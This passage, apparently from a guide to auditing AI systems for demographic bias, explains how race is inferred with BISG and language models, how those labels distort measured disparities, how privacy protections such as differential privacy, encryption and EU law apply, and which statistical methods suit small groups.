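Suppose someone has the surname Hallowby and lives in a neighbourhood of about 3,500 people, both invented for this example. The second column gives the racial make-up of all Hallowbys. The third column shows how many of every million Americans in each racial group live in the neighbourhood.

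| Group | Share of Hallowbys | Residents per million | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 60% | 5 | 3.00 | 18.6% |
| Black | 30% | 40 | 12.00 | 74.3% |
| Hispanic | 4% | 10 | 0.40 | 2.5% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 1% | 5 | 0.05 | 0.3% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 1% | 10 | 0.10 | 0.6% |
| Multiple races | 4% | 15 | 0.60 | 3.7% |
| Total | 100% | | 16.15 | 100% |

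Most Hallowbys are white, but a Black American is eight times as likely as a white American to live in this neighbourhood. The probability that this person is Black therefore rises from 30% to 74% (12 ÷ 16.15).

If the neighbourhood instead had 20 of every million white Americans and 5 of every million Black Americans, the same surname would give a Black probability of about 10%. BISG would then classify a Black Hallowby living there as white. This matches a finding, cited by Dasanaike, that BISG is most likely to misclassify members of racial minorities as white if they live in wealthy, educated and politically active neighbourhoods.

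The formula also assumes that surname and place are unrelated among people of the same race. Badrinarayanan and colleagues note, for example, that Asian Americans named Kim are more common in places such as Los Angeles's Koreatown. *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023) shows that such links cause systematic errors.

### Why BISG stops at six groups

BISG can return only the categories in its source data, and the census surname tables use the six categories in the example. To repeat the Boston hospital's audit of 26 groups with BISG, an auditor would need to know what share of people named Hallowby are Korean, Cuban or Portuguese. The standard tables don't have those figures, so BISG would combine the hospital's five Asian groups into one.

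The broad categories also make the method less accurate. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues point out in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) that people in the "Asian" category have different surnames and tend to live in different places, depending on their origins. For example, an Asian American named Gupta is more likely than other Asian Americans to live in the eastern United States and to have a higher income.

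Estimates vary in quality even across the six broad groups. *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?* (2025) tested a version of BISG that also uses first names on patient records. It distinguished Hispanic patients from others very well (AUC 0.94), but American Indian and Alaska Native patients much less well (AUC 0.68). One problem is that the census surname list leaves out names held by fewer than 100 people, many of them minority surnames. Standard BISG uses the same generic starting point for every unlisted name. *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (2026) replaces that starting point with a model's prediction from the name itself.

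Overall accuracy hides differences between groups. *STRATA* (2025) reports that BISG correctly classifies 85% of Florida voters. When Dasanaike tested it on equal numbers of white, Black, Hispanic and Asian voters from the same state, accuracy was 68%. BISG correctly classified 87% of the white voters but only 49% of the Black voters. That test used counties, which give less information than neighbourhoods, so BISG can probably do somewhat better.

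Language models can infer finer categories because the user can name any categories in the prompt. In Dasanaike's test on Florida voters, Gemini 3 Flash classified 84% of voters correctly, and 82% of Black voters. Much of its advantage over BISG came from first names, which BISG didn't use. With only the surname and county, its accuracy fell to 76%.

Names don't always contain enough information to tell finer categories apart. Gemini identified 97% of Armenian Orthodox voters in Lebanon but only 12% of Roman Catholic ones. An audit might therefore get usable labels for Korean patients, whose surnames are often distinctive, but poor labels for Caribbean patients, who may share surnames with other Black Americans.

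### Turning probabilities into single labels

An auditor can use BISG probabilities as weights. The Hallowby in the table would count as 0.74 of a person in the results for Black people and 0.19 in the results for white people. Many organisations instead give each person the most likely label, which undercounts minorities even when the probabilities are correct. If 100 people each have a 30% chance of being Black and a 70% chance of being white, about 30 of them are Black, but all 100 get the label "white".

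Dong and colleagues compared the race labels in a commercial voter file with the stated race of 6.4 million North Carolina voters. The labels undercounted Native American voters by 32.8%, African-American voters by 28.2%, Asian voters by 20.1% and Hispanic voters by 14.9%, and overcounted white voters by 10.1%. Inaccurate probabilities caused 16.3 percentage points of the African-American undercount, and assigning each voter the most likely race caused the other 11.9.

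To be careful, some analysts label only people who have at least an 80% probability of belonging to one group. In North Carolina, this made the undercount worse and left 32% of voters without a label. Both rules also tend to miss people of colour in mostly white areas, and Dong and colleagues warn that these people may face the most discrimination.

If an auditor needs a single label for each person, Dong and colleagues recommend choosing the labels jointly, so that the number of people assigned to each group matches the sum of the probabilities for that group. In North Carolina, this removed the part of the error that came from labelling, while accuracy fell only from 84.4% to 84.1%. The method can't correct errors in the probabilities themselves.

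### How wrong labels change a gap

Random mistakes make groups look more alike. Suppose a system makes errors on 10% of one group and 20% of another group of the same size, and 15% of the labels in each group get swapped at random. The measured error rates are then:

- First group: 0.85 × 10% + 0.15 × 20% = 11.5%
- Second group: 0.85 × 20% + 0.15 × 10% = 18.5%

The gap shrinks from 10 points to 7, and much more if one group is small. With 900 people in the first group and 100 in the second, the people labelled as the second group would include 135 from the first and 85 from the second. The measured error rates would be 10.2% and 13.9%, a gap of less than 4 points.

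Real labelling mistakes are rarely random, so they can also inflate a gap. Xin and colleagues matched 1.85 million North Carolina voters with average car insurance premiums for people of their age and gender in their postcode. The table shows how much more per month each group would pay than white voters.

| | Self-reported race | Effect of mixing groups alone | Inferred race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
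| Hispanic | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |

For the middle column, Xin and colleagues gave everyone the average premium of their self-reported group, then compared people by inferred race. Every gap shrank, as in the invented example. With actual premiums, the gap for Black voters exceeded the true gap, probably because people in high-premium areas were also more likely to be labeled "Black", whatever their race. The largest gap was among Hispanic voters when race was self-reported, but among Black voters when it was inferred.

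After adjusting for age, gender and local economic conditions, the premium gap for Black voters was still larger by inferred race ($2.27) than by self-reported race ($1.74). But these premiums varied only by postcode, age and gender, so location strongly affected both the inferred race and the outcome. The distortion may be smaller when neighbours get different outcomes.

### When errors go with the outcome

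Using probabilities as weights avoids having to assign each person to a single group, but it can still hide a disparity. Suppose 200 loan applicants share a surname and a neighbourhood, and half are Black and half white. BISG correctly gives each of them a 50% chance of being Black. If the lender approves 60 of the white applicants and 40 of the Black ones, the true gap is 20 points. But every applicant counts equally towards both groups, so the weighted approval rate is 50% for each and the estimated gap is zero.

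The same thing happens whenever race affects the outcome in ways that surname, place and other recorded facts don't capture. In North Carolina, McCartan and colleagues found a gap of 54.6 percentage points between Black and white voters in Democratic registration, but the weighted BISG estimate was only 24.1 points.

Their correction, BIRDiE, compares the outcomes of people who live in the same place but have different surnames. If neighbours with typically Black surnames are more likely to be Democrats than those with typically white ones, BIRDiE attributes the difference to race. This raised the estimate to 48.5 points. However, BIRDiE assumes that surnames are unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race in the same place, which is risky when evaluating a résumé screener that reads names.

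Marriage can also break the assumption, which is a particular problem for audits that combine race with gender. Dasanaike (2026) tested BISG with first names on voters in six states in *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation*. The method correctly classified 64.8% of Asian men but 55.2% of Asian women, largely because many women take the surname of a husband of another race.

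Among Asian women registered with one of the two main parties, 35% of those with a white partner were Democrats, compared with 52% of those with an Asian partner. Because the method tended to count women with white husbands as white, BIRDiE estimated the gender gap in party registration among Asian voters at 9.4 points, when the true gap was 5.2.

Dasanaike reduced the error from 4.2 to 1.2 points by using maiden names where they appeared as middle names and otherwise ignoring surnames that women shared with their partners. But this made the estimated gender gap in turnout among Black voters less accurate, so auditors can't assume it will improve estimates for every group.

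Another approach is to use the context of the decision, including its outcome, as evidence about race. In mortgage data, for example, lenders deny Black applicants more often, so a denial slightly raises the probability that an applicant is Black. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (Kwegyir-Aggrey, Durvasula and colleagues, 2024) tests this on about 1.5 million mortgage applications from five states. Its estimated approval rates were closer to the true rates than BISG's for all four racial groups. A related method gave what the paper calls "near-perfect" estimates of party membership by race in North Carolina. The paper shows the gains in charts but doesn't give a number for the improvement.

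Those tests favoured the new methods. The mortgage records had no names, so BISG could use only location. The new methods also learned from the known race of 70% of the mortgage applicants and half of the voters. An auditor with that many labels could usually calculate the gap directly. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues suggest that a small labelled sample would help, which is plausible, but these experiments don't show how small it could be.

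### When people don't answer

LinkedIn invites its US members to state their race, and about 6% have done so. A voluntary sample like this can mislead however large it is. Suppose a job recommender works well for 80% of white members and 70% of Black members. White members are equally likely to answer whether or not it works well for them, but Black members are twice as likely to answer if it does. Among those who answer, the recommender would appear to work well for 82% of Black members and 80% of white members, reversing the real gap.

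LinkedIn tried to correct for this by reweighting. The analyst estimates each member's chance of answering from what the company already knows, such as age or occupation. A respondent with a 5% chance then counts as 20 people, and one with a 10% chance as 10. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the results showed the right direction of bias, but the team struggled to get its size right. If members' decisions to answer depend on something the company hasn't recorded, reweighting can't correct for it.

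LinkedIn would also have had to recalibrate the method for every AI system it tested. Instead, it combined BISG with the survey answers in an encrypted measurement system. Osoba and colleagues say calibrating BISG for LinkedIn's members remains future work, so the new system may still get the size of a gap wrong.

Missing answers also limit what researchers know about how well race inference works. Dong and colleagues had to leave out 2.3 million North Carolina voters who hadn't stated their race, about 26% of the total. Inference may work better or worse for people who don't state their race, including the many pymetrics applicants who left it out.

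Some demographic labels arrive too late for an audit. *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?* found that delays in recording patients' race distorted estimates of health disparities, and that inferring the missing labels didn't reliably correct those estimates.

### Choosing a source

Auditors should ask people for their demographic labels by default, and use annotators when the suspected harm depends on appearance. When asking is illegal or impractical, auditors can infer labels for broad groups instead. They should then keep the inferred probabilities and check whether the method works equally well for men and women.

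Where the law allows, asking a random sample of the people in the audit how they identify, and following up with those who don't reply, is also worthwhile. A random sample of a thousand people, most of whom answer, can be more useful than a far larger group of volunteers. Comparing their answers with the inferred labels shows roughly how much the labels distort a gap between broad groups. If the audit needs results for Korean or Brazilian people and nobody has asked people whether they belong to those groups, the auditor should list the groups as untested.

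## Protecting the people whose labels are collected

Demographic labels collected to find discrimination can also be used to discriminate. Finer audits need more labels for each person, and each extra label makes it easier to identify the person a record describes.

### How added labels single people out

Suppose a company audits a screening program on 10,000 applicants. It records seven racial groups, two sexes, nine age bands, whether each applicant is disabled, and three sexual orientations. That makes 7 × 2 × 9 × 2 × 3 = 756 subgroups, or cells, averaging about 13 people each.

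The average is misleading because categories differ so much in size. Suppose the racial groups make up 60%, 13%, 13%, 7%, 4%, 2% and 1% of applicants, and that 10% of applicants are disabled, 5% are gay and 5% are bisexual. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the two sexes are equal in size, as are the nine age bands, and that all the axes are independent. The table shows how many people would probably be alone in their cell.

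| Axes recorded | Cells | Average people per cell | People alone in their cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race, sex and age | 126 | 79 | Fewer than 1 |
| The same, plus disability | 252 | 40 | 19 |
| The same, plus sexual orientation | 756 | 13 | 113 |

The risk is also much higher in the smallest racial group than in the largest. With all five axes, about 11 of the 6,000 people in the largest group (0.2%) are alone in their cell, compared with about 14 out of 100 in the smallest.

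Re-identifying someone who is alone in a cell, which means linking their nameless record to them, takes some outside knowledge. But a colleague may well know an applicant's race, sex, rough age and disability. If the company's file leaked with the names removed, that colleague could pick out any of the 19 people who are unique on those four axes and learn their sexual orientation and the program's decision. Andrus and Villeneuve (2022), in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, warn that marginalised people can remain vulnerable to re-identification even after a company "anonymises" its data.

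Sharing a cell with others doesn't always keep a person's result private. If four people share a cell and the program rejected all four, anyone who knows that a friend is in that cell also knows that the friend was rejected.

### Comparing successive reports

Results for large groups can also reveal information about one person, if someone can subtract one result from another. Suppose a hospital reports in March that its software made errors on 6 of 40 Korean patients, and in June that it made errors on 7 of 41. Anyone who knows which patient was added can tell that the software made an error on that patient.

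The same trick works within a single report. If a company publishes results for 300 disabled applicants and for the 299 who are under 70, subtraction gives the result for the one who is 70 or older. Fine-grained reports offer many more chances to do this. The five axes above make 756 full combinations, but a company that also reports every broader group, such as "women" or "disabled women", publishes results for 2,879 overlapping groups.

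### Reuse and harm to groups

A company may also use the labels for something other than the audit. Andrus and Villeneuve give the example of PATTERN, a tool that the US government developed in 2019 from demographic data and criminal histories. It was meant to assess prisoners' risk of reoffending and guide them towards suitable programmes. In March 2020 the Bureau of Prisons was told to use it to decide whom to move to home confinement during the pandemic, a use its designers had not planned for.

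Other organisations may also want the data. Government agencies increasingly request information that companies hold, and a label that is harmless today could become dangerous under a different government. Far fewer Grindr users disclosed their HIV status after learning that the dating app had shared it with analytics firms.

None of these organisations collected its data for a fairness audit. The cases show what can happen to sensitive data in general, and Andrus and Villeneuve don't estimate how often audits lead to anything similar.

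Collecting labels can harm even people who never gave one. If enough members of a group describe themselves, a company can learn what their behaviour has in common and recognise other members by it, so refusing to answer gives a person little protection. Andrus and Villeneuve point to US immigration authorities, who bought phone location data to model the movements of undocumented immigrants.

Results by group can also mislead the public about the group. If a table shows that a recidivism tool gives one race higher scores, readers may blame that group and overlook the policing that produced the arrest records. And whoever holds the labels usually decides what counts as unfair, so a company could collect sensitive data from marginalised people and then choose a measure that makes it look good.

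### Adding noise to each person's label

Differential privacy adds calibrated random noise to limit what anyone can learn about one person. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and a smaller ε means more noise and more privacy.

In the local version, the noise goes into each person's record before anyone analyses it. A method M satisfies the definition if, for any two true answers x and x′ and any set of possible outputs S:

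Pr[M(x) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) is in S]

At an ε of 2, for example, e^ε is about 7.4, so any recorded label is at most about 7.4 times as likely for a Korean person as for a Cuban person. Nobody can therefore be certain from the label alone whether the person is Korean or Cuban.

Randomised response is a simple way to do this. For a question with k categories, the computer keeps the true answer with probability e^ε ÷ (e^ε + k − 1) and otherwise replaces it with one of the other categories at random. The table shows how often the true answer is kept for the 6 categories common in American data and for the 26 groups from the Boston hospital.

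| ε | e^ε | True label kept, 6 categories | True label kept, 26 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.4 | 60% | 23% |
| 4.5 | 90 | 95% | 78% |

Finer categories therefore reduce accuracy even when the privacy guarantee stays the same, and small groups are affected most. Suppose 50 of 10,000 patients are Korean, and the hospital uses 26 categories with an ε of 2. About 11 of the 50 keep the label "Korean", while about 307 other patients receive it by chance. The hospital knows the replacement rates, so it can subtract the number of false "Korean" labels it expects. But its estimate of the number of Korean patients would still have a standard deviation of about 89, which is larger than the true count of 50.

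### Adding noise to the published result

An organisation that people trust with their true labels can add the noise later, to the totals it publishes, which usually distorts the results much less. One person can change a count of errors by at most 1, so the organisation needs only enough noise to hide a change of that size. The standard method is to add a random number from a Laplace distribution with mean zero and standard deviation √2 ÷ ε.

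With an ε of 0.5, the noise is about 2.8 errors, regardless of group size. For a group of 2,000 whose size is already public, this adds about 0.14 percentage points of uncertainty to the error rate. For a group of 20, it adds about 14 points, on top of the sampling error that small groups already have. Keeping the added uncertainty below one point would require at least 283 people in every cell, but in the example with 10,000 applicants, even the largest cells have only about 270.

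Adding noise to the counts protects against subtracting one report from another. If the hospital had added noise to both reports on Korean patients, the difference between the March and June counts would have been uncertain by about 4 errors, enough to hide what happened to one patient.

This protection weakens as the organisation publishes more. If each person belongs to only one cell, the organisation can release noisy error counts for all 756 cells at a total ε of 0.5. But when several results include the same person, the ε values add up, so ten such reports at an ε of 0.5 each could reach a total of 5, a much weaker guarantee. An organisation that wants to publish results by race, by gender and by their combination every month therefore has to add more noise to each figure or accept less privacy.

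### Minimum cell sizes

A simpler rule is to publish nothing about any group smaller than a set minimum, such as 20 people. This rule is easy to explain and leaves the remaining figures exact.

The problem with a minimum cell size is that it hides a larger share of small groups than of large ones. If every cell in the 756-cell example had exactly its expected number of people, a minimum of 20 would hide 10% of the largest racial group, but it would hide all 700 people in the three smallest racial groups and every gay or bisexual applicant of any race. The company added the extra axes for the people in these smaller groups.

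A minimum group size also doesn't stop readers from subtracting one large group's figures from another's, since both of the hospital's reports on Korean patients would meet the minimum. If a company hides only one cell but publishes the row total, readers can work out the missing figure, so the company has to hide a second cell as well.

An auditor can reduce the loss by examining small cells internally and publishing them only as part of a larger group. The report should mark the hidden cells as withheld, because a reader may assume a blank cell means the auditor found no problem.

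### LinkedIn's encrypted system

Noise and minimum group sizes limit what an audit reveals to its readers. A company also has to limit what its own staff can see, since they would normally need a table of names, races and results to run the audit. In June 2026, Osoba and colleagues described a system LinkedIn has built that avoids creating that table.

It involves two teams. The responsible AI team, which runs the test, has information about members' race. The product team has the results of the AI system under test. The calculation works as follows:

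1. The responsible AI team takes the race that some members gave in a voluntary survey and applies randomised response, with an ε of 4.5 and six categories. This changes 5.26% of the answers. It combines them with probabilities estimated from members' surnames and postcodes, then slightly alters probabilities above 0.825 so that nobody can spot the survey answers by how certain they look.
2. The team encrypts the member IDs and the race probabilities, sends them to the product team and deletes its readable copy. The product team can't read either. It adds its own layer of encryption to the IDs, shuffles the rows and sends them back.
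3. The product team encrypts its own member IDs and test results and sends those over. The responsible AI team adds its layer to these IDs. The encryption gives the same code whichever team goes first, so the same member now has the same doubly encrypted ID in both tables. The team matches the rows without learning whose they are, then deletes the IDs.
4. The responsible AI team unlocks the race probabilities, which no longer have IDs attached, and uses them to weight the test results, which are still encrypted. A method called additive homomorphic encryption makes this possible. It lets someone add encrypted numbers together, or multiply them by ordinary numbers, without decrypting them.
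5. The product team decrypts only the totals and divides them to get a rate for each group.

To illustrate the last two steps, suppose three members have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 of being Black, and the system made an error on the first and third. The weighted number of errors is 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8, and the weighted number of people is 1.0, so the error rate for Black members is 80%. The responsible AI team multiplies both totals by the same random number, say 7, before sending them to the product team. The product team sees 5.6 and 7.0, whose ratio is still 80%, but can't tell what the original totals were.

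Neither team ever holds a member's identity, race probabilities and test result together in readable form. LinkedIn considered simpler designs, such as storing randomised survey answers in an encrypted table. Badrinarayanan and colleagues explain that the company rejected this one partly because it would have kept a lasting record that deliberately listed the wrong race for some members. Members can also opt out of the measurement in their privacy settings.

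### What LinkedIn found

Osoba and colleagues checked that the encrypted arithmetic works by computing the most complicated of their measures on 40,000 artificial searches with known answers. The system's results were within 0.0003 of those answers.

Osoba and colleagues then measured two real systems. The first ranks members, and they tested whether it placed some people lower than equally relevant people near them. They found no significant sign of this in the top six positions. But they compared only two groups, with Black, Hispanic and Native American members in one and everyone else in the other, because six categories would have left too little data on each pair. The result therefore can't rule out a problem for Native American members that was offset by good results for Hispanic members.

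The second system recommends items to members, and this time the team kept all six categories. The 96% confidence intervals for recommendation quality overlapped for every group, which LinkedIn counts as "low bias". Oddly, all six groups scored below 80% of the average for the full test data. Osoba and colleagues think this is because the team had to leave out people outside the United States and residents of some states with stricter privacy laws, so the people measured differed from the system's users as a whole.

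These are weak grounds for believing that the two systems are fair. Two confidence intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference between the groups is statistically significant, so LinkedIn's test will miss some real gaps. Weighting members by their race probabilities can also hide a gap, and the intervals don't account for uncertainty in those probabilities.

The system was also expensive to build. Testing and debugging cost at least ten times as much as for a comparable one-party system, mostly because many bugs appeared only when the two teams' programs interacted. A small employer is unlikely to try to build such a system on its own.

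### How Airbnb and Meta do it

Airbnb's Project Lighthouse and Meta's Variance Reduction System address similar problems with different protections. The table follows the comparisons by Badrinarayanan and colleagues and by Osoba and colleagues, who have a stake in their own design.

| | LinkedIn | Airbnb | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Rankings and recommendations | Acceptance of guests' bookings | Delivery of adverts |
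| Source of race data | Names, postcodes and a survey | An outside partner's labels of perceived race | Names and postcodes |
| Outside organisations involved | No | Yes | Yes |
| Main protection against re-identification | Noise in the survey answers | k-anonymity and p-sensitivity | Noise in the totals |

Under k-anonymity, at least k people must share every combination of identifying details in a dataset. If k is 5 and only two Korean women over 60 appear, the company has to merge them into a broader category, such as Asian women over 60, or remove them. P-sensitivity covers groups whose members share the same identifying details and also have the same sensitive value. It aims to stop someone who knows all of a person's other details from working out the sensitive one. Both methods protect people by making the data coarser or less exact, which removes detail that a fine-grained audit needs.

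Osoba and colleagues argue that adding noise to the survey answers protects people better than adding it to the totals, because it protects each person before the calculation starts. That is true of the survey answers, but LinkedIn's noise doesn't cover the test results. Noise in a total can hide both a person's group and what the system did to them.

LinkedIn's encryption protects its two teams from each other, but both work for the same company, and the encryption couldn't stop managers who decided to pool the data. The company also already has the names and postcodes it needs to estimate members' race. An independent outside partner makes that kind of misuse harder, though members then have to trust another organisation.

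### What encryption leaves exposed

Encryption hides the inputs to a calculation, but the result can still reveal them. If a group contains one person, the group's error rate is that person's result, even if the encryption is perfect. If a company runs the system in March and again in June, anyone who sees both results can subtract one from the other, as with the hospital's reports.

Osoba and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on rules to deal with it, including legal approval for each measurement, minimum group sizes and a ban on certain measurements. If a company tells people their data is "encrypted throughout", they would therefore also need to know the smallest group it reports on, who sees the results and how often it repeats the measurement.

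### European law on sensitive labels

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to "special categories" of personal data. According to the notes to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, these cover race, ethnicity, health, genetics, sexuality, religion and other beliefs, political views, union membership, and biometric data used to identify someone.

An organisation needs a specific legal ground to use special categories of data, which include race. That ground can be the person's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Age and gender aren't special categories, so an audit by either is much easier to arrange than one by race.

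The EU's AI Act provides one of these grounds. It originally allowed only providers of "high-risk" AI systems, a category that includes hiring software, to use special categories of data to find and correct bias. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced that permission with a broader one in a new Article 4a. The new permission also covers providers of other AI systems and models, and "deployers", the organisations that use AI systems.

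The change matters for finer audits because the provider of a screening program may know little about each employer's applicants. An employer can check its own jobs separately and now has a legal basis for using racial data to do so.

The use must be exceptional and "strictly necessary", and the organisation has to meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough.
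- The organisation restricts reuse and applies state-of-the-art security and privacy protection, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).
- It controls and documents access, and gives it only to authorised people who have a duty of confidentiality.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
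- Its records explain why it needed the sensitive data and why other data would not have worked.

The permission already applies in December 2026. The duties on high-risk systems start later, on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The European Union introduced the permission early so that providers could prepare. For deployers and for systems that aren't high-risk, Article 4a creates no obligation to look for bias.

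An auditor who wants to split "Asian" into Korean, Chinese and Indian will probably have to explain why the broad category isn't enough. The Boston hospital's results support that explanation because they show that broad categories can hide real differences. Adding an axis just to see what turns up will be harder to justify. In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities recommended clear limits on the permission's scope and robust safeguards, the National Law Review reported.

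Two of the conditions could hinder good audits. An outside auditor may count as another party, in which case a company could not simply hand over the labels. Deleting the data after correcting a bias protects people but makes it harder to check a year later whether the correction lasted.

Permission to use demographic labels also does not guarantee that any are available. Osoba and colleagues doubt that their method would transfer easily to Europe, which has no equivalent of the standard American categories or the census tables behind them. The importance of migration status, religion, Roma descent and African descent varies by country.

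The GDPR itself may change too. On 21 October 2026, EU governments agreed their negotiating position on a separate set of amendments (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They want to keep the existing definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. They still had to negotiate with the European Parliament at that point, so auditors should work from the current GDPR for now.

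### Is it safer not to collect labels?

The argument for not collecting demographic labels is that nobody can leak, sell or demand data that doesn't exist. All the methods above reduce the risk, but they depend on a company following its own rules for years, including after a change of owner or government.

Andrus and Villeneuve reject the idea that more data is always the answer. They think that in some cases the main harm comes from deploying a system at all, and that measuring its bias distracts from that. They also point out that small studies and interviews can reveal unequal treatment without a large database of sensitive labels.

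When a company ignores race, its software can still discriminate because other information can stand in for race, and the company loses the means to notice. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many American states and local authorities left race out of their records, which obscured how vulnerable Black, Indigenous and Latino communities were until the data improved. The audit of pymetrics found adverse impact in individual jobs only because many applicants had stated their race.

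A company can also benefit from not collecting demographic labels, because evidence of discrimination creates legal liability if the company has no plan to fix it. Protecting privacy is therefore sometimes a convenient reason to give for not collecting them. This protects people less than it seems to when the company has their names and addresses, because it could use those to estimate their race at any time.

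The balance depends on the label. Recording someone's race reveals somewhat more than their name and address already suggest, but recording their sexual orientation or immigration status may reveal a secret that could lead to them losing their job or home. For those labels, auditors should usually start with interviews or an anonymous survey, and build a linked dataset only if they have good reason to suspect a serious problem. Collecting any sensitive label is hard to defend if the company does not intend to act on the result.

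Who controls the data also matters. Andrus and Villeneuve favour data trusts, in which an independent trustee manages people's data for them, and data cooperatives, in which members pool their data and decide together how others may use it. Some Indigenous peoples already run their own data collection, and have used it to replace outsiders' "blood quantum" rules with their own definitions of membership. These arrangements would give people a say in which categories an audit uses and what it counts as unfair. But companies have little reason to work with such groups unless someone forces them to.

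A company can also limit the damage by asking fewer people. If it surveys a random 1,000 of its 100,000 applicants, it collects no new labels from the other 99,000 that could be exposed. But a group that makes up 1% of the applicants will have only about ten people in the sample. The company could invite more people through organisations that the group trusts, but those volunteers may differ from its other applicants.

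## Estimating performance when groups are small

Ten or twenty people are too few to show reliably how well a system works for their group. An auditor who ignores this will mistake chance differences for disparities, but excluding every small group means missing some real disparities.

### How chance produces gaps

Suppose a system makes errors on 10% of the people in every group, and an auditor has data on 20 people from each. The standard error, roughly the typical distance between a measured rate and the true one, is

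√(true rate × (1 − true rate) ÷ number of people) = √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 20) = 0.067

or 6.7 percentage points. Among 100 such groups, about 12 will show no errors at all and about 4 will show an error rate of 25% or more, although the system treats them all identically.

The more groups an auditor creates from the same data, the wider the gap between the best and worst of them. Here are the average results for 2,000 people when the true error rate is 10% for everyone:

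| Number of groups | People in each | Average gap between highest and lowest error rates |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 1 point |
| 10 | 200 | 7 points |
| 100 | 20 | 30 points |

*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) found an upward bias in all six summaries of disparity it examined, including the gap between the best and worst groups. An auditor who compares 40 languages and 15 age bands could therefore find a larger disparity among languages than among age bands even if the system works equally well for everyone.

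One of those summaries, the variance of the group rates, is easy to correct. On average, the observed variance equals the true variance plus the average squared standard error, so the auditor can subtract the average squared standard error. For the 100 groups of 20, the observed variance would be about 6.7² = 45, and subtracting 45 leaves zero, which is the true variance.

Estimating the uncertainty of the corrected figure is harder. Many auditors would use the bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws people at random from the data and recalculates the result. But redrawing adds noise, so Lum and colleagues correct for that too. They simulated 5,000 people in 100 groups with identical true performance. The ordinary bootstrap's 95% intervals never contained the true between-group variance of zero, while the doubly corrected intervals contained it more than 99% of the time.

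They then tested a model that predicts from 1994 census data whether someone earns over $50,000 a year. The uncorrected intervals indicated that its true positive rate differed by race and by age. The corrected intervals included a difference of zero, so they did not rule out equal performance.

### Intervals that work for small counts

A confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for the true rate. The usual 95% interval, the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable for small groups. If a system makes no errors on 20 people, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval contains only zero, as if the true rate were known to be zero.

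The Wilson interval avoids this by including every possible true rate under which the observed count would not be surprising.

| Errors among 20 people | Usual 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 16% |
| 2 | −3% to 23% | 3% to 30% |
| 5 | 6% to 44% | 11% to 47% |

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compares uncertainty intervals for language model evaluations, where small samples cause the same problem. It finds that the usual interval, based on the central limit theorem, and the bootstrap perform poorly, and that Bayesian intervals and better-suited classical ones are much more reliable.

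All these intervals assume independent observations. If 20 recordings come from 3 speakers, the auditor has closer to 3 independent observations than 20.

### How many people an auditor needs

Before collecting data, an auditor can work out how large a group must be for a test to have a good chance of detecting a given gap. Suppose the error rate for everyone else is r and the group's true rate is g. For a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the gap, a rough formula is

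people needed = (1.645 × √(r(1 − r)) + 0.84 × √(g(1 − g)))² ÷ (g − r)²

This assumes that the auditor tests only whether the group does worse, and has enough data on everyone else to treat r as known. If r is 10%, the numbers are:

| Group's true error rate | Gap | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20 points | 20 |
| 20% | 10 points | 70 |
| 15% | 5 points | 250 |
| 12% | 2 points | 1,470 |

So 20 people are enough to find a very large disparity, but not one that doubles a group's error rate.

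When an audit compares true positive rates, the sample size that matters is the number of positive cases in the smaller group, as Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) point out in *KAISEN*, a study of audit methods for clinical risk models. If a model misses 20% of one group's true cases and 10% of everyone else's, the auditor needs about 70 true cases from that group to detect the difference. When only 6% of visits lead to the outcome, as with critical outcomes at the Boston hospital, the auditor needs nearly 1,200 visits from the group to find that many cases.

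### Correcting for many tests

A p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if the true gap were zero. Auditors usually flag a group when its p-value is below 0.05. In the example with 20 people per group, this means flagging any group with five or more errors. An auditor who checks 100 groups with no true disparities will flag about four on average and has a 99% chance of flagging at least one. With the 2,592 subgroups that Himmelreich and colleagues count for Europe, a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 130 false alarms.

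A multiple-testing correction sets a stricter standard. The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm to at most 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the average share of false alarms among the flagged groups. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each one its own limit:

limit = rank × 0.05 ÷ number of tests

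The auditor then finds the last p-value at or below its limit, and flags that group and every group ranked before it. With eight groups, the Bonferroni limit is 0.05 ÷ 8 = 0.00625, and the results might look like this:

| Rank | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | No correction | Benjamini–Hochberg | Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.00625 | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.0125 | Flag | Flag | – |
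| 3 | 0.020 | 0.01875 | Flag | Flag | – |
| 4 | 0.024 | 0.025 | Flag | Flag | – |
| 5 | 0.041 | 0.03125 | Flag | – | – |
| 6 | 0.12 | 0.0375 | – | – | – |
| 7 | 0.35 | 0.04375 | – | – | – |
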